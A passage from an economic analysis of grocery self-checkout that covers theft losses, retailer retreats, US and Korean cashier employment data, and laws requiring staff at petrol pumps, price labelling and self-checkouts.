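| Grabango, self-checkout minus cashiers | 3.29% | $31,500 | 46 months |

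Shrink alone does not make the machines a bad investment in any of these rows, but shrink combined with a smaller labour saving can. In 2003, analysts expected a saving of at most 120 hours a week. If the high-theft shop saved that much instead of 200 hours, it would lose $12,200 a year before paying for the stations. A chain could therefore sensibly remove self-checkout from one shop and add more in the next town.

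Shops can also reduce the losses. Hopkins found that missed scans, the most common problem, occur in 1% to 4.8% of transactions and cost €2.50 each on average. When the screen asks shoppers to check or rescan an item, more than 80% correct the mistake themselves. Shoppers who leave without paying for anything are much rarer but cost €88 each, and one retailer reduced such cases by 28% with exit gates. Retailers do not know how much of the loss is deliberate, and their estimates of the share due to theft ranged from 6% to 80%.

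The Grocer reports that self-checkout losses have probably risen as a share of store sales since 2018, but Convenience Store, another trade magazine, reports that total losses are no higher. Both can be true if shops have cut other losses while more sales have moved to the machines.

### How often customers need help

Beck surveyed more than 6,000 attendants at nine large retailers for ECR Retail Loss' *Working on the ‘Front Line’ of Retail Self-checkout* (2022). The attendants reported that age checks, security tags and warnings from the scales each needed their attention many times an hour. They also regularly dealt with barcodes that would not scan and trouble with loose fruit and vegetables. Most attendants (59%) usually worked alone, and 63% said they could not cope with their machines or could cope only when the shop was quiet.

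Shoppers notice the faults too, but many put up with them. In 2025, The Grocer commissioned a survey of more than 1,000 British shoppers who used self-checkout. Only 15% said they never got the "unexpected item" warning, and 62% named technical problems as a disadvantage. Yet 54% preferred the machines, while 30% preferred staffed lanes. The survey left out people who avoid self-checkout altogether, so it overstates the machines' popularity.

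When buying a few items, 79% of shoppers used self-checkout, but only 32% did so for a large weekly shop. This helps explain why the machines handle 54% of transactions in Hopkins's study but only 41% of sales. A supermarket that relies on weekly shops will therefore need staffed lanes for some time, whatever its cashiers do, unless it finds a machine that suits a full trolley. Sainsbury's and Marks & Spencer have been trying self-checkouts with conveyor belts for this purpose.

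### Which retailers retreated

The largest retreat was at Dollar General, an American discount chain with almost no unionised staff. The company had expanded self-checkout to more than 11,000 shops in 2022, but in spring 2024 it stopped offering the service in about 12,000, according to Estrada (2025) in *Dollar General CFO says shoplifting problem is ‘well in our control’*. It had used AI to analyse hundreds of thousands of purchases and find the shops with the most theft and scanning errors. Its chief executive, Todd Vasos, cited shrink and a wish for more contact between staff and customers (Fortune, 2024). The remaining machines have a five-item limit and are mostly in busy shops with low shrink, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Dollar General Voids Self-Checkout at 12,000 Stores, Citing Shrink*.

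In the quarter that ended in January 2025, Dollar General's shrink was 0.68% of sales lower than a year earlier, a drop of about $70 million. A year later it had fallen by roughly another 0.8% of sales, according to MarketBeat's *Dollar General Q4 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Removing self-checkout cannot explain all of this, because the company was also holding less stock and changing its supply chain. But on these figures, the company has little reason to bring the machines back.

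In March 2024 Target, another American chain, limited self-checkout to ten items at most of its nearly 2,000 shops, giving speed as its reason. The limit was still in force in May 2025, when Target updated *Express Self-Checkout is Getting Guests on Their Way Sooner* (2024) to report that transactions had become nearly 8% faster across both kinds of checkout. More customers were also choosing staffed lanes.

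Booths, a grocer in northern England, decided in 2023 to remove self-checkouts from all but two of its 28 shops. Its managing director, Nigel Murray, said the chain prided itself on customer service and "you can't do that through a robot", according to Fortune (2023). Which?'s *Unexpected item in bagging area* notes that the two exceptions were the chain's busiest shops. Even Booths, then, wanted self-checkout where queues were longest. British trade reporting in 2025 still treated the removal as the chain's policy.

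Morrisons, a much larger British chain, said in 2024 that it had gone "a bit too far" with self-checkouts. Its chief executive, Rami Baitiéh, said customers with full trolleys disliked the machines, and he blamed the machines for more shoplifting. But the company had identified only about 20 shops that needed fewer of them, according to Retail Gazette's *Morrisons pulls back on self-checkouts*. A month later it began trying handheld scanners, so it was changing the kinds of self-service it offered more than giving up self-service.

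Walmart has drawn a lot of attention for removing self-checkout from a handful of shops, three in New Mexico in 2023 and one each in Missouri and Ohio in 2024. According to Grocery Dive, the company cited feedback from employees and customers, shopping behaviour and the needs of the particular shops. Retail Customer Experience's *Walmart reverses course on self-checkout in some stores* (2025) reports that police received 509 calls at the Missouri shop, in Shrewsbury, from January to May 2024 and 183 in the same months of 2025, after the machines had gone. This is weak evidence about other shops, because Shrewsbury's record was unusually bad and might have improved anyway.

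The removals have continued slowly. In March 2026 Walmart brought back cashiers at one of its five Philadelphia shops, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Walmart’s rollback of self-checkout continues* (2026). It is also extending an AI scanning tool to modernise self-checkout in half of its shops, according to El Cronista. Retail Systems' *Walmart Removing Self-Checkout* (2025) reports that, out of thousands of shops, more than ten had self-checkout removed over the previous year.

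Several of the retreats lasted, but the machines kept spreading. The total in use almost certainly rose in 2025, because shipments were close to their peak and most stations old enough to need replacing were sold when annual sales were much lower. It probably rose again in 2026, when Colruyt was still adding stations in Belgium, though there is no full-year figure yet. Dremin reports that the number of German shops with fixed self-checkout grew by 143% in two years, and Lidl began putting the machines in its standard British shops in late 2024.

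Beck surveyed 93 retailers for ECR Retail Loss' *Global Study on Self-checkout in Retail* (2022), and 66% said that self-checkout losses were becoming more of a problem. But Beck concluded that few retailers with the machines could realistically imagine doing without them. Theft and customers' preferences have influenced where retailers put the machines and how many items people may scan, but they have not reversed the overall trend towards self-checkout.

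### So-so automation

Even a profitable machine may do little for the economy as a whole. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for technology that displaces workers but raises productivity only a little.

Automation can affect the demand for labour in two ways. The displacement effect is the loss of work when a machine takes over tasks that people used to do. The productivity effect is the work created in tasks that machines do not do when automation cuts costs. The firm may lower its prices and sell more, or its customers and owners may have more to spend elsewhere.

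Total wages equal the value of output multiplied by labour's share of it. If automation reduces that share from 60% to 57%, output has to grow by about 5.3% to keep total wages the same. Whether it grows that much depends on how much cheaper the machine is. A machine that does $100 of work for $95 displaces as many workers as one that does it for $30, but it saves $5 instead of $70.

The example supermarket shows how small the productivity effect can be. Its six stations remove a net 200 hours of paid work a week. With high theft, the shop gains $71,000 a year, which would pay for only 68 hours a week even if all of it were spent on labour at $20 an hour somewhere in the economy. The gain in the base example would pay for 140 hours a week. Making and repairing the machines creates some more work, but not nearly enough to make up the difference in the high-theft case.

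Acemoglu and Restrepo use self-checkout as an example because the machine does so little of the work. Acemoglu told MIT's news office in 2022 that the kiosks would not change productivity much but could have fairly large effects on low-skilled service workers. An automatic telephone exchange connected the call after a few seconds of dialling, whereas a self-checkout station leaves the scanning and bagging to the customer. Productivity statistics count only paid hours, so they record a gain when work moves to customers.

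The statistics also leave out the benefit of shorter queues, which 49% of shoppers in The Grocer's survey named as an advantage of self-checkout. If the extra stations save people ten minutes of waiting, the time they spend scanning may be worth it. Whether self-checkout is so-so therefore depends partly on how much time shoppers save, which neither the wage bill nor the sales figures measure.

A machine is also easier to delay when it brings only a small gain. In the base example, the shop could pay $104,000 a year for a second attendant and still gain $42,000. With extra shrink of 2.5%, the same attendant would turn a yearly gain of $71,000 into a loss of $33,000, unless the attendant also prevented some of the theft.

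### How workers affect theft and faults

That last condition is the main difficulty for the fourth view, because theft and faults depend partly on the staff. The retailers in Beck's 2018 study considered attendants the most important way to control losses, and thought one for every five or six machines was about right. In the 2022 survey, the largest group of attendants oversaw seven or more machines, and 96% of respondents said that extra staff would help. The respondents had an interest in saying so, but the retailers held a similar view.

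An attendant decides whether to check a bag or just clear the warning. About a third of attendants surveyed reported violence or verbal abuse at least weekly, which gives many of them good reason not to challenge a shopper. Avoiding confrontation raises shrink without anyone intending to resist the machines. Ignoring theft to discredit self-checkout would count as resistance, but it would look the same in the stock count, and nobody has shown that it is common.

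Workers can also make faults harder for managers and politicians to ignore. Walmart listed employee feedback among its reasons for removing machines. Unions have made theft part of their case for staffing laws, and some shops in Long Beach, California, closed their machines after the city passed such a law. Theft and worker pressure are hard to separate as causes in such cases, because the workers were complaining about theft.

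The evidence favours theft and customer service over organised resistance as the main reason Dollar General and Target cut back on self-checkout. They retreated furthest of the American chains but have very few union members, and Dollar General chose where to cut back based on shops' losses. If workers' pressure had been the main cause, the retreats should have been largest where unions were strongest.

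The overlap also gives grocery unions something to bargain with. In the high-theft shop, a second attendant would have to prevent $104,000 of the $125,000 in extra losses to cover their whole wage, which is a lot to expect of one person. Preventing half of the losses would cover 60% of the wage. A union that asks for more staff beside the machines can therefore point to savings that offset part of the cost, which is harder for dockers to do when they ask for an operator on every crane.

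## Whether checkout staffing fell

The four views imply different trends in the number of cashiers. If resistance fails, cashier jobs should have disappeared as the machines spread, in union and non-union shops alike. If workers can delay a machine or bargain over its use, the losses should be later or smaller where unions are strong. If theft and customers determine how fast the machines spread, there may have been few losses to prevent. The example supermarket can't be used to test these views because its saving of 200 hours a week is an assumption.

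### American cashiers since 1999

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers about the jobs their staff do. Its estimates cover cashiers in every kind of business, including petrol stations, restaurants and pharmacies.

| | Cashiers (millions) | Change since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 3.16 | |
| May 2003 | 3.46 | +9.5% |
| May 2008 | 3.55 | +2.4% |
| May 2011 | 3.31 | −6.5% |
| May 2019 | 3.60 | +8.5% |
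| May 2020 | 3.33 | −7.3% |
| May 2025 | about 3.1 | about −7% |

Self-checkout was rare in 1999. By 2019 it was common, and the country had about 435,000 more cashiers. By May 2025 the number had fallen by about half a million, or 14%. The earliest figure comes from the bureau's *1999 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*. The latest comes from its *Employment for the largest occupations, May 2025* (2026), which rounds to the nearest 100,000.

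Cashiers were already becoming a smaller part of the American workforce while their number was still growing. The bureau's figures imply that there were about 25.8 cashiers for every 1,000 jobs in 2011, 24.5 in 2019 and 22.3 in 2022.

The bureau expects the decline to continue. Its *Occupations with the largest job declines*, published in August 2026, projects that the number of cashier jobs will fall by 200,600, or about 6%, between 2025 and 2035. This is the largest projected loss of any occupation, mainly because few occupations are as large. Bank teller and data entry keyer jobs are projected to fall by larger percentages, 13% and 26% respectively.

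In 2024, the bureau projected that the number of cashiers would fall 11% from 2023 to 2033, to 2.84 million. It attributed the decline to self-service checkouts and online shopping, but did not estimate how much each would contribute. It now projects a smaller fall of 10% from 2024 to 2034, to 2.91 million.

Employers could make cuts of this size without dismissing anyone, by leaving about one in 18 vacated jobs unfilled. The 2024 projection implied a loss of about 31,000 jobs a year, but it also included 543,000 openings a year from cashiers retiring or moving to other occupations.

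### Other reasons the number changed

The fall between 2008 and 2011 followed the financial crisis. The country lost 231,000 cashier jobs, but only about 18,000 of those were in grocery stores, according to the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2008* and *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*. The national total then rose to a new peak while shops kept installing machines. The recession therefore explains this fall much better than self-checkout does.

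The pandemic also reduced the number of cashiers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 264,000 fewer in May 2020 than a year earlier. Restaurants lost 15% of their cashiers, as did pharmacies and other health and beauty shops. Food shops, which stayed open, lost 4%. Many of these cashiers lost their jobs because customers stayed at home rather than because of self-service checkouts.

Online shopping removes the need for a cashier. In *Diffusion of E-Commerce and Retail Job Apocalypse*, Chun, Joo and colleagues (2020) used 30 billion credit card transactions to measure how quickly spending moved online in different South Korean counties. They estimate that the shift between 2010 and 2015 reduced employment in physical shops by about 172 workers per county. That estimate covers all shop workers, not just cashiers, and measures the effect of online shopping rather than self-service checkouts.

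But online orders can also create work inside a shop. For *The Future of Retail Grocery Store Labor*, Fisher and Gallino (2022) interviewed executives at 15 large retailers, most of them grocers. They describe how, when online orders surged during the pandemic, employees picked goods from the aisles that customers would once have picked themselves. This is the reverse of self-checkout, which shifts work from employees to customers, so a supermarket that does both may need fewer cashiers but no fewer employees.

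Between 2003 and 2011, cashier jobs rose from 267,000 to 353,000 in the category that includes warehouse clubs and Walmart's supercentres. This increase doesn't rule out cuts in individual shops, because a chain could have employed fewer cashiers in each shop but more in total by opening enough new shops.

Counting cashiers by job title causes errors in both directions. The bureau's description of a cashier includes overseeing self-checkout stands, so someone who moves from a staffed lane to the attendant's post still counts as a cashier. A worker who moves from the checkout to filling online orders drops out of the cashier count, even if the employer, hours and pay stay the same.

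Sudden shifts also show up slowly in the survey because the bureau combines about three years of responses to estimate the mix of jobs in an industry. The national series is good evidence that self-checkout did not eliminate cashiers as automatic lifts eliminated lift operators, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the machines removed 50,000 jobs or 300,000.

### Cashiers in food shops

Food shops are a better place to look for an effect because they installed the machines first. Cashiers have become a smaller share of their staff, although changes in how the bureau groups industries make the fall look larger than it was.

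| | Shops included | Cashiers | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Grocery stores, old industry codes | 1,043,020 | 34.6% |
| 2011 | Grocery stores, new industry codes | 834,870 | 33.8% |
| 2019 | Grocery and specialist food shops | 865,150 | 29.7% |
| 2020 | Grocery and specialist food shops | 828,510 | 28.5% |
| 2022 | Grocery and specialist food shops | 813,550 | 27.3% |
| 2023 | Grocery and specialist food shops | 840,920 | 27.7% |

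The 2001 figures come from the bureau's *2001 National Industry-Specific Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*, which counted many convenience stores with petrol pumps as grocery stores. New industry codes later grouped those shops with petrol stations. The bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2003* shows 219,000 fewer cashiers in grocery stores than in 2001, although the national total of cashiers was close to its peak. Most of that drop must have come from the reclassification.

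The figures from 2019 onwards add specialist shops such as butchers, which probably employ fewer cashiers for their size, so part of the fall since 2011 is artificial too. The years from 2019 to 2023 are easier to compare. If cashiers had kept their 2019 share of food-shop jobs, there would have been about 902,000 of them in 2023. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 841,000, about 61,000 fewer.

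Self-checkout could plausibly account for a change of this size. In the FMI survey of American food retailers described earlier, the machines' share of transactions rose from about 15% in 2018 to 30% in 2021. Turning that into hours takes three steps:

1. The machines took over about 15% of all transactions.
2. Self-checkout baskets are smaller than average. At the ratio in Hopkins's study, 15% of transactions is about 11% of sales.
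3. In the example supermarket, the attendant's hours use up a third of the cashier hours that the machines replace. If that is typical, the net saving is about 7.6% of cashier hours.

Between 2019 and 2022, cashiers' share of food-shop staff fell by 8.3%, from 29.7% to 27.3%, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. The calculation is too rough to expect such a close match. Hiring people to pick online orders would also have reduced the cashiers' share, even if no cashier had left.

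The number of cashiers in food shops, the shops best known for self-checkout, has since recovered almost to its 2019 level. The bureau's *Food and Beverage Stores*, a category that includes off-licences, gives 933,680 for 2025. The figure for 2019 was about 940,000. Over the same period, the country as a whole lost half a million cashiers. Cashiers now make up a smaller share of food shop workers, but growth in the shops' total employment has offset nearly all of that decline.

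There is also little sign that food shops now use less labour. Between 2021 and 2025, total staff hours fell by only about 0.5%, while output per hour fell by about 2.3%. The machines may have saved hours that shops then used for other work, or most of the saving may have come before 2021. Either way, these figures fit Acemoglu and Restrepo's description of self-checkout as so-so automation better than they fit the vendors' promises.

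### The larger fall in general stores

Much of the national decline since 2019 happened in general merchandise shops, a category that includes Walmart, Target and Dollar General. The number of cashiers in these shops fell by 23%, from 765,000 in 2019 to 587,000 in 2022, although their total employment rose slightly. Food shops lost 6% of their cashiers over the same period. (The bureau's *Cashiers in food and beverage stores earned an average of $12* notes that its food-shop figures leave out supercentres and warehouse clubs, even though they sell a lot of groceries.)

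All three chains have few or no union members, whereas several of the largest supermarket chains bargain with the UFCW. We would expect this pattern if unions had protected cashiers. It is the most encouraging national evidence for the view that resistance changes the terms of automation, but it isn't strong. Many food shops have no union either, and the bureau's figures do not separate them from unionized ones. The bureau also changed its estimation method in 2021 and its industry codes in 2022. And if a chain merged its cashiers into a broader job that includes stacking shelves and collecting online orders, the figures could show thousands fewer cashiers even though nobody had been laid off.

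### Jobs, hours and workload

Even a perfect count of cashiers would miss some of the effects on them. Suppose again that the example supermarket has 40 cashiers who each work 20 hours a week, and that self-checkout reduces the checkout work from 800 hours a week to 600. The supermarket could respond in several ways.

| What the shop does | Cashiers | Hours paid per person | Hours spent at checkouts | Work per checkout hour |
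|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (before the machines) | 40 | 20 | 800 | Normal |
| Does not replace ten people who leave | 30 | 20 | 600 | Normal |
| Cuts everyone's hours | 40 | 15 | 600 | Normal |
| Uses the spare hours to stack shelves | 40 | 20 | 600 | Normal |
| Does not replace twelve people who leave | 28 | 20 | 560 | 7% more |

If the shop cuts everyone's hours, each cashier loses a quarter of their pay, but the bureau records no loss because there are still 40 cashiers. If it leaves ten jobs unfilled, as Andrews's managers described, the bureau records a 25% loss, although nobody who worked there is worse off. If it leaves twelve unfilled, the remaining 28 cashiers have 560 hours to do 600 hours of work.

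How a retailer sets its staffing budget affects which of these happens. Most of the retailers in Fisher and Gallino's interviews forecast the amount of each task and multiplied it by a standard time. One assumed, for example, that a cashier scans 25 items a minute. Under this method, checkout hours fall almost automatically once customers scan their own items. Two or three retailers instead set each shop's payroll as a fixed percentage of its expected sales. In those shops, self-checkout does not change the total hours until head office lowers the percentage.

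Fisher and Gallino also heard that finance departments often cut the finished budget by a flat percentage, sometimes to meet a quarterly profit target. One retailer called this its "productivity initiative". The workload did not shrink to match, so employees left jobs such as cleaning undone. Because such cuts can leave a shop short of staff regardless of its checkouts, it is harder to attribute understaffing to the machines.

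### Studies of individual businesses

Most of the studies that follow individual businesses come from South Korea, where sales jobs have declined for longer than in the United States. *AI cashiers conspire to drive down retail worker numbers* reports that the number of cashiers and other sales staff fell by about 453,000, or 15%, between 2013 and 2023, to 2.6 million. But the category includes people who sell cars, cosmetics and financial products, so the decline is weak evidence about checkouts.

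In *From Human Cashiers to Machine*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues examined daily sales records from January 2021 to May 2023 for 20 shops in a Korean office-supplies chain, three of which installed self-checkout during that time. They used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in shops that got the machines with the change over the same period in shops that did not. For example, if the number of cashiers fell by 6% in the first group and 2% in the second, the method would attribute 4 percentage points of the fall to the machines.

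After the machines arrived, transactions at the staffed tills fell by about 16%, and the average purchase there grew by 7%. The number of cashiers working on a given day fell by only 4%, so each cashier served about 10% fewer customers. The average shop had 2.6 cashiers a day, so a 4% cut meant one fewer cashier roughly every nine days. The cut was larger in quiet periods (6%) than at peak times (3%).

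Even this small effect is uncertain. When Kim and colleagues compared each shop that had the machines with its single closest match, they found no fall in cashiers. They found a fall of about 3% only when they used two or more matches. The paper reports a significant fall in one passage and describes staffing as stable in another. Because the result is based on only three shops, one manager's decision could have produced much of it.

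Another problem with the measure is that Kim and colleagues counted everyone who rang up at least one sale that day. A cashier whose shift shrank from eight hours to four would still count, so the study could miss a large cut in hours. It could also report a cut that never happened, because a cashier who spent the whole day helping customers at self-checkout would not count.

Research on Korean restaurants is just as divided. Kiosks there let customers order and pay without speaking to anyone. Yoon (2023), in *Technology adoption and jobs*, found from survey data that kiosks had little effect on the number of full-time or part-time workers, but that restaurants with kiosks paid part-time workers less and used fewer unpaid family members. These results came mainly from franchises. Independent restaurants that adopted kiosks raised full-time workers' wages.

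The Korea Employment Information Service, a government institute, reached a different conclusion. It looked at 605 businesses that had introduced kiosks and found that each lost 0.21 sales and serving workers on average, according to QSR Media's *Digital kiosks in South Korea reduce restaurant staff by 11.5%*. That is about one job for every five restaurants, but it amounts to 11.5% because the average staff was only about 1.8. Most of those affected were temporary or day workers, and the number of full-time positions rose slightly. Tablets on the tables, which also take orders, reduced serving staff by 7.6%, according to *Computerized ordering crashes human employment*.

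The two restaurant studies may disagree less than they seem to. Yoon counted all workers, including cooks, so the loss of one server in every five restaurants would be a smaller percentage of the total and harder to detect. Also, only one of the studies may have counted day workers.

Kiosk Marketplace's *Kiosks helping to reduce staff at South Korean restaurants* (2024) reports that the government study also found that the remaining staff worked longer hours. If their hours rose by 5%, total serving hours would have fallen by about 7% instead of 11.5%. If their hours rose by 13%, the total would not have fallen at all, and the restaurants would have replaced casual workers with longer shifts for everyone else.

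None of these studies found anything like the collapse in telephone operators' jobs, but they covered small businesses. An office-supplies shop with two or three cashiers still needs someone at the till, so it has less room to cut staff than a supermarket that can close four of its twelve lanes.

### Understaffing

If shops cut more staff than the machines can replace, the remaining workers should notice. The Shift Project (2024), a Harvard research programme, asked 14,778 employees of 135 large American service companies how often there were too few people to get all the work done. 25% answered "always" and 28% "often". The share answering "always" was 29% among workers whose workplace had self-checkout and 23% among those whose workplace did not.

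That gap of six percentage points is consistent with excessive cuts but does not prove them. Grocers and pharmacies are more likely than most employers to have self-checkout, and they may have been short of staff anyway. Understaffing might also have led some shops to buy the machines because they could not fill their vacancies. Comparing workers before and after their shop installed the machines would help separate these possibilities, but the survey covers only one point in time.

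The survey also recruits workers through social media advertisements rather than at random, and people with a grievance may be more willing to respond. This probably affects the overall level of complaint more than the gap between workplaces with and without self-checkout, since unhappy workers could come from either. But if self-checkout itself made workers more willing to respond, it would distort the gap.

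### What attendants do all day

A shop can keep the same number of staff but change their jobs. *Pseudo-Automation* (2024) uses its title to describe technology that shifts work from employees to customers instead of doing it. The study draws on interviews with current and former American cashiers who had worked with self-checkout.

The cashiers described three changes. At a staffed lane they had served one customer at a time, but at self-checkout several people could need them at once. They also saw customers mainly when something had gone wrong, so more of the job was fixing problems and enforcing rules. And the staffed lanes became harder work, because customers with a few simple items now used the machines, while those with large and awkward purchases still came to the cashiers.

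The Korean office-supplies data fit that last point. After self-checkout arrived, the average purchase at the staffed tills grew and each cashier served fewer customers. A manager who looked only at transactions per cashier could therefore wrongly conclude that the cashiers had become less productive.

Self-checkout can also cause conflict between attendants and customers. An attendant who checks a bag may seem to be accusing the customer of theft. The cashiers in *Pseudo-Automation* tried to avoid arguments by blaming the machine or by being unusually helpful. A budget based on scans per minute leaves out this effort.

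A Food 4 Less worker gives a similar account in the Los Angeles Times' *The problem with self-checkout at the grocery store* (2024). After the shop installed the machines, many customers still queued for a cashier, some gave up and left, and the staff had more work and more angry customers. This is one employee's opinion piece, but it is consistent with the interviews and with Beck's survey of attendants.

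In *A Study on the Impact of Introducing Self-Checkout Machines on Employees' Work*, Hidaka (2025) analysed online comments and surveyed cashiers in Japan. Hidaka concluded that self-checkout currently needs much the same management as a staffed till. Machines that only take payment, while a cashier still does the scanning, probably reduce stress more. They presumably also save fewer hours, so retailers may have less reason to buy the machines that workers would prefer.

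### Data that would settle the question

The best evidence would be weekly records of paid hours in several hundred shops, from at least a year before self-checkout arrived until two or three years after. The records would need to separate hours at staffed lanes, hours attending the machines and hours on other tasks, so that a researcher could tell whether checkout hours were cut or moved to other work. The records would also need to include the number of items sold, since a shop that keeps the same hours while selling 10% more items has still increased the workload.

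To isolate the effect of the machines, a researcher would compare shops that had just installed them with shops in the same chain that were still waiting for them. If the chain starts with its busiest shops, or with those that struggle to hire, staffing trends in the two groups would have differed even without the machines. Choosing the order of installation by lottery would avoid this problem at almost no cost to the chain.

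Payroll records could also show whether individual cashiers kept their hours, moved to another department, left by choice or lost their jobs. With records from enough shops with and without union contracts, a researcher could test whether the contracts made a difference, which Andrews could not do.

Retailers already have most of these records. The companies that Fisher and Gallino interviewed typically set a monthly payroll budget for each shop, and one kept 2,500 time standards for its tasks. But the companies spoke only on condition of anonymity, and a retailer in a dispute over staffing has little reason to publish figures that its union could use.

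## Whether laws that require staff hold a machine back

A union that cannot win a second attendant by contract can ask lawmakers to require one. Unlike a contract with one grocer, a law also binds non-union rivals in the same place. American states had already passed laws of this kind for two earlier machines that reduced retail work, the self-service petrol pump and the barcode scanner.

### Petrol pumps

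New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949, and Oregon in 1951. Station owners, not attendants, lobbied for the New Jersey ban. In the usual account, Irving Reingold opened a station in Hackensack with 24 self-service pumps and sold petrol for 18.9 cents a gallon when others charged 21.9. Rivals who could not match the price persuaded the legislature to outlaw self-service as a fire risk. Jobs became part of the argument later, and Oregon's statute came to list unemployment among the reasons for its ban.

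Many other states also banned self-service at first, usually through their fire codes, but most had dropped the bans by the end of the 1970s. Oregon's voters kept theirs in 1982, by about 58% to 42%. The state relaxed the ban in rural counties in the 2010s and ended it in August 2023, after 72 years. But in the more populous counties, attendants must still serve at least half of a station's pumps, and the price must be the same at all of them. In 2025, New Jersey was the only state that still banned self-service.

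The bans on self-service fuel delayed the machines far longer than any strike delayed the printers' computers. The bans lasted partly because they applied to every station in the state, so a station that employed attendants did not lose customers to a cheaper one nearby.

Johnson and Romeo (2000), in *The Impact of Self-Service Bans in the Retail Gasoline Market*, estimated that the bans raised gasoline prices by only about 3 to 5 cents a gallon, or 45 to 75 cents for a 15-gallon tank. New Jersey drivers may not have noticed, because the state's fuel tax was among the lowest in the country until 2016.

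The best evidence on jobs comes from states that allowed self-service. In *Customer-Employee Substitution* (2017), Basker, Foster and Klimek used census records from 1977 to 1992 and found that self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump than similar full-service ones. This suggests that a ban on self-service saves about a quarter of attendants' jobs at stations that would otherwise have switched. The estimate is rough because a station that switches may also add pumps or open a shop that needs its own staff.

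A law can keep a labour-replacing technology out for decades. But the bans on self-service petrol are weak evidence of workers' power, because business owners got the first one passed.

### Barcode scanners

Retail unions played a larger part in the laws on barcode scanners. Before scanners, staff stuck a price on every tin and packet. Once the checkout computer held the prices, a label on the shelf was enough. The retail clerks' union feared that the staff who did the pricing would lose their jobs, and consumer groups feared that shoppers would no longer notice when they were overcharged. Together they persuaded several states, including Michigan, Massachusetts and New York, to require a price on every item. Shops in those states could still use scanners, but they had to keep paying staff to price items.

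Bergen, Levy and colleagues (2008), in *When Little Things Mean a Lot*, estimated what these laws cost shoppers by comparing supermarket prices in New York, New Jersey and Connecticut, which are close together but had different rules. Prices were about 25 cents an item, or nearly 10%, higher where the law applied. Shops that were exempt because they used electronic shelf labels had prices in between. Bergen and colleagues concluded that the laws cost at least ten times as much as shoppers could have gained from fewer pricing errors.

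An effect of 10% is hard to believe, because a supermarket's entire wage bill is around a tenth of its sales, and putting price stickers on goods is a small part of the work. Some other difference between the areas probably contributed. The results for the exempt shops still suggest that the laws raised prices, but perhaps by much less than 10%.

It is less clear whether the laws delayed scanners. In 1976 BusinessWeek ran an article called "The Supermarket Scanner That Failed", but scanners also spread slowly in states without these laws, because the equipment was expensive and too few products carried a bar code. Emek Basker estimated in 2012 that scanners raised a shop's labour productivity by only about 4.5% in the first few years. With so little to gain, some shops may well have waited longer because the laws would still make them price every item. Bergen and colleagues measured prices,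 not adoption dates, so their study cannot settle the question.

Scanners eventually became standard whether or not a state had an item-pricing law, and the laws then lost support. New York's expired in 1991, though some counties passed their own. Michigan repealed its law in 2011 over the grocery union's objections, and in 2012 Massachusetts let food shops install price checkers in the aisles instead of pricing each item. Michigan's law had preserved some pricing work for more than thirty years without keeping scanners out. This supports the view that resistance affects the terms on which a machine is adopted, but not whether it is adopted.

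### How self-checkout laws developed

The first restrictions on self-checkout covered only certain goods. California banned the sale of alcohol through the machines in 2011, according to the bill text in CalMatters' *SB 442* (2025). In 2019 the Oregon AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, proposed a much broader limit of two self-checkout stations per grocery shop. It hoped to put the proposal to voters in November 2020, but the measure never reached the ballot, Rosenquist and Stilley report in *From Long Beach to Providence* (2026).

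California's legislature then considered two bills. SB 1446 would have required one employee for every two self-checkout stations, and CalMatters' *SB 1446* (2024) records it as failed. Its successor, SB 442, dropped the ratio and instead required shops to keep at least one staffed lane open whenever self-checkout was open. It also limited self-checkout to 15 items and required 60 days' notice before a shop introduced the machines.

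SB 442 also failed, though without a final vote. A committee postponed a hearing on 29 August 2025, and CalMatters lists no later action. The bill was not on the list for the Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026). The last day of regular business in the two-year session was 31 August 2026, according to the California Grocers Association's *Grocery Industry Notches Win on Surveillance Pricing* (2026), so the bill died.

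Cities moved faster. Long Beach, a city of about 450,000 people south of Los Angeles, approved an ordinance in August 2025 that took effect on 21 September, according to the law firm Seyfarth (2025). It requires one employee for every three stations. Costa Mesa and Santa Ana, also in southern California, passed nearly identical rules that took effect in April and June 2026. Costa Mesa has promised to review the effects in 2027, according to the city's *Self-Checkout Ordinance* (2026).

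Rhode Island passed the first state law in June 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It doesn't limit the number of machines, though its sponsors had wanted much stricter rules. My Backyard News' *Senate OKs Lawson bill to establish limits on grocery self-checkouts* (2024) describes an earlier version that allowed no more than six stations and required a staffed lane for each one. The 2026 House bill began with a limit of eight stations, according to LegiPlex's *Rhode Island 2026 Regular Session* (2026).

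The table shows what each measure would mean for a shop with six stations.

| Measure | Staff needed for six stations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon initiative, 2019 | Six stations not allowed | Never reached the ballot |
| California SB 1446, 2024 | Three attendants | Failed |
| Rhode Island bill, 2024 | Six staffed lanes | Passed the Senate but did not become law |
| California SB 442, 2025–26 | One staffed lane | Lapsed |
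| Long Beach, Costa Mesa and Santa Ana | Two attendants | In force |
| Rhode Island law, 2026 | Two staffed lanes | In force from January 2027 |

Long Beach's council also started with a stricter ratio, one employee for every two stations, before settling on one for every three. SB 442 failed even though it would have required fewer staff than any of the laws that passed.

More places may pass such laws. Hughes (2026) reports in Local News Matters on a San Francisco proposal to require one cashier for every three machines. Rosenquist and Stilley report that in mid-2026 bills were also pending in Massachusetts, Ohio and New York City, while those in Connecticut and Washington had died when the legislatures adjourned.

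### The arguments for and against

Supporters of staffing laws argue that too few employees watch the machines, which makes theft easier and puts staff at risk. Andrea Zinder, president of the local grocery union, complained that members had to oversee up to seven stations while serving at a staffed lane or cleaning up spills, according to UFCW Local 324's *Workers, Community Applaud Long Beach City Council Action on Regulating Self-Checkout*. Zinder also said companies used the machines to cut jobs.

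Another argument is that customers who dislike self-checkout cannot always shop elsewhere. According to SB 442's findings, many Californians have only one grocery shop within practical reach. Legal Newsline reported that Valarie Lawson, the Senate sponsor of Rhode Island's bill, said relying too much on the machines frustrated both shoppers and workers.

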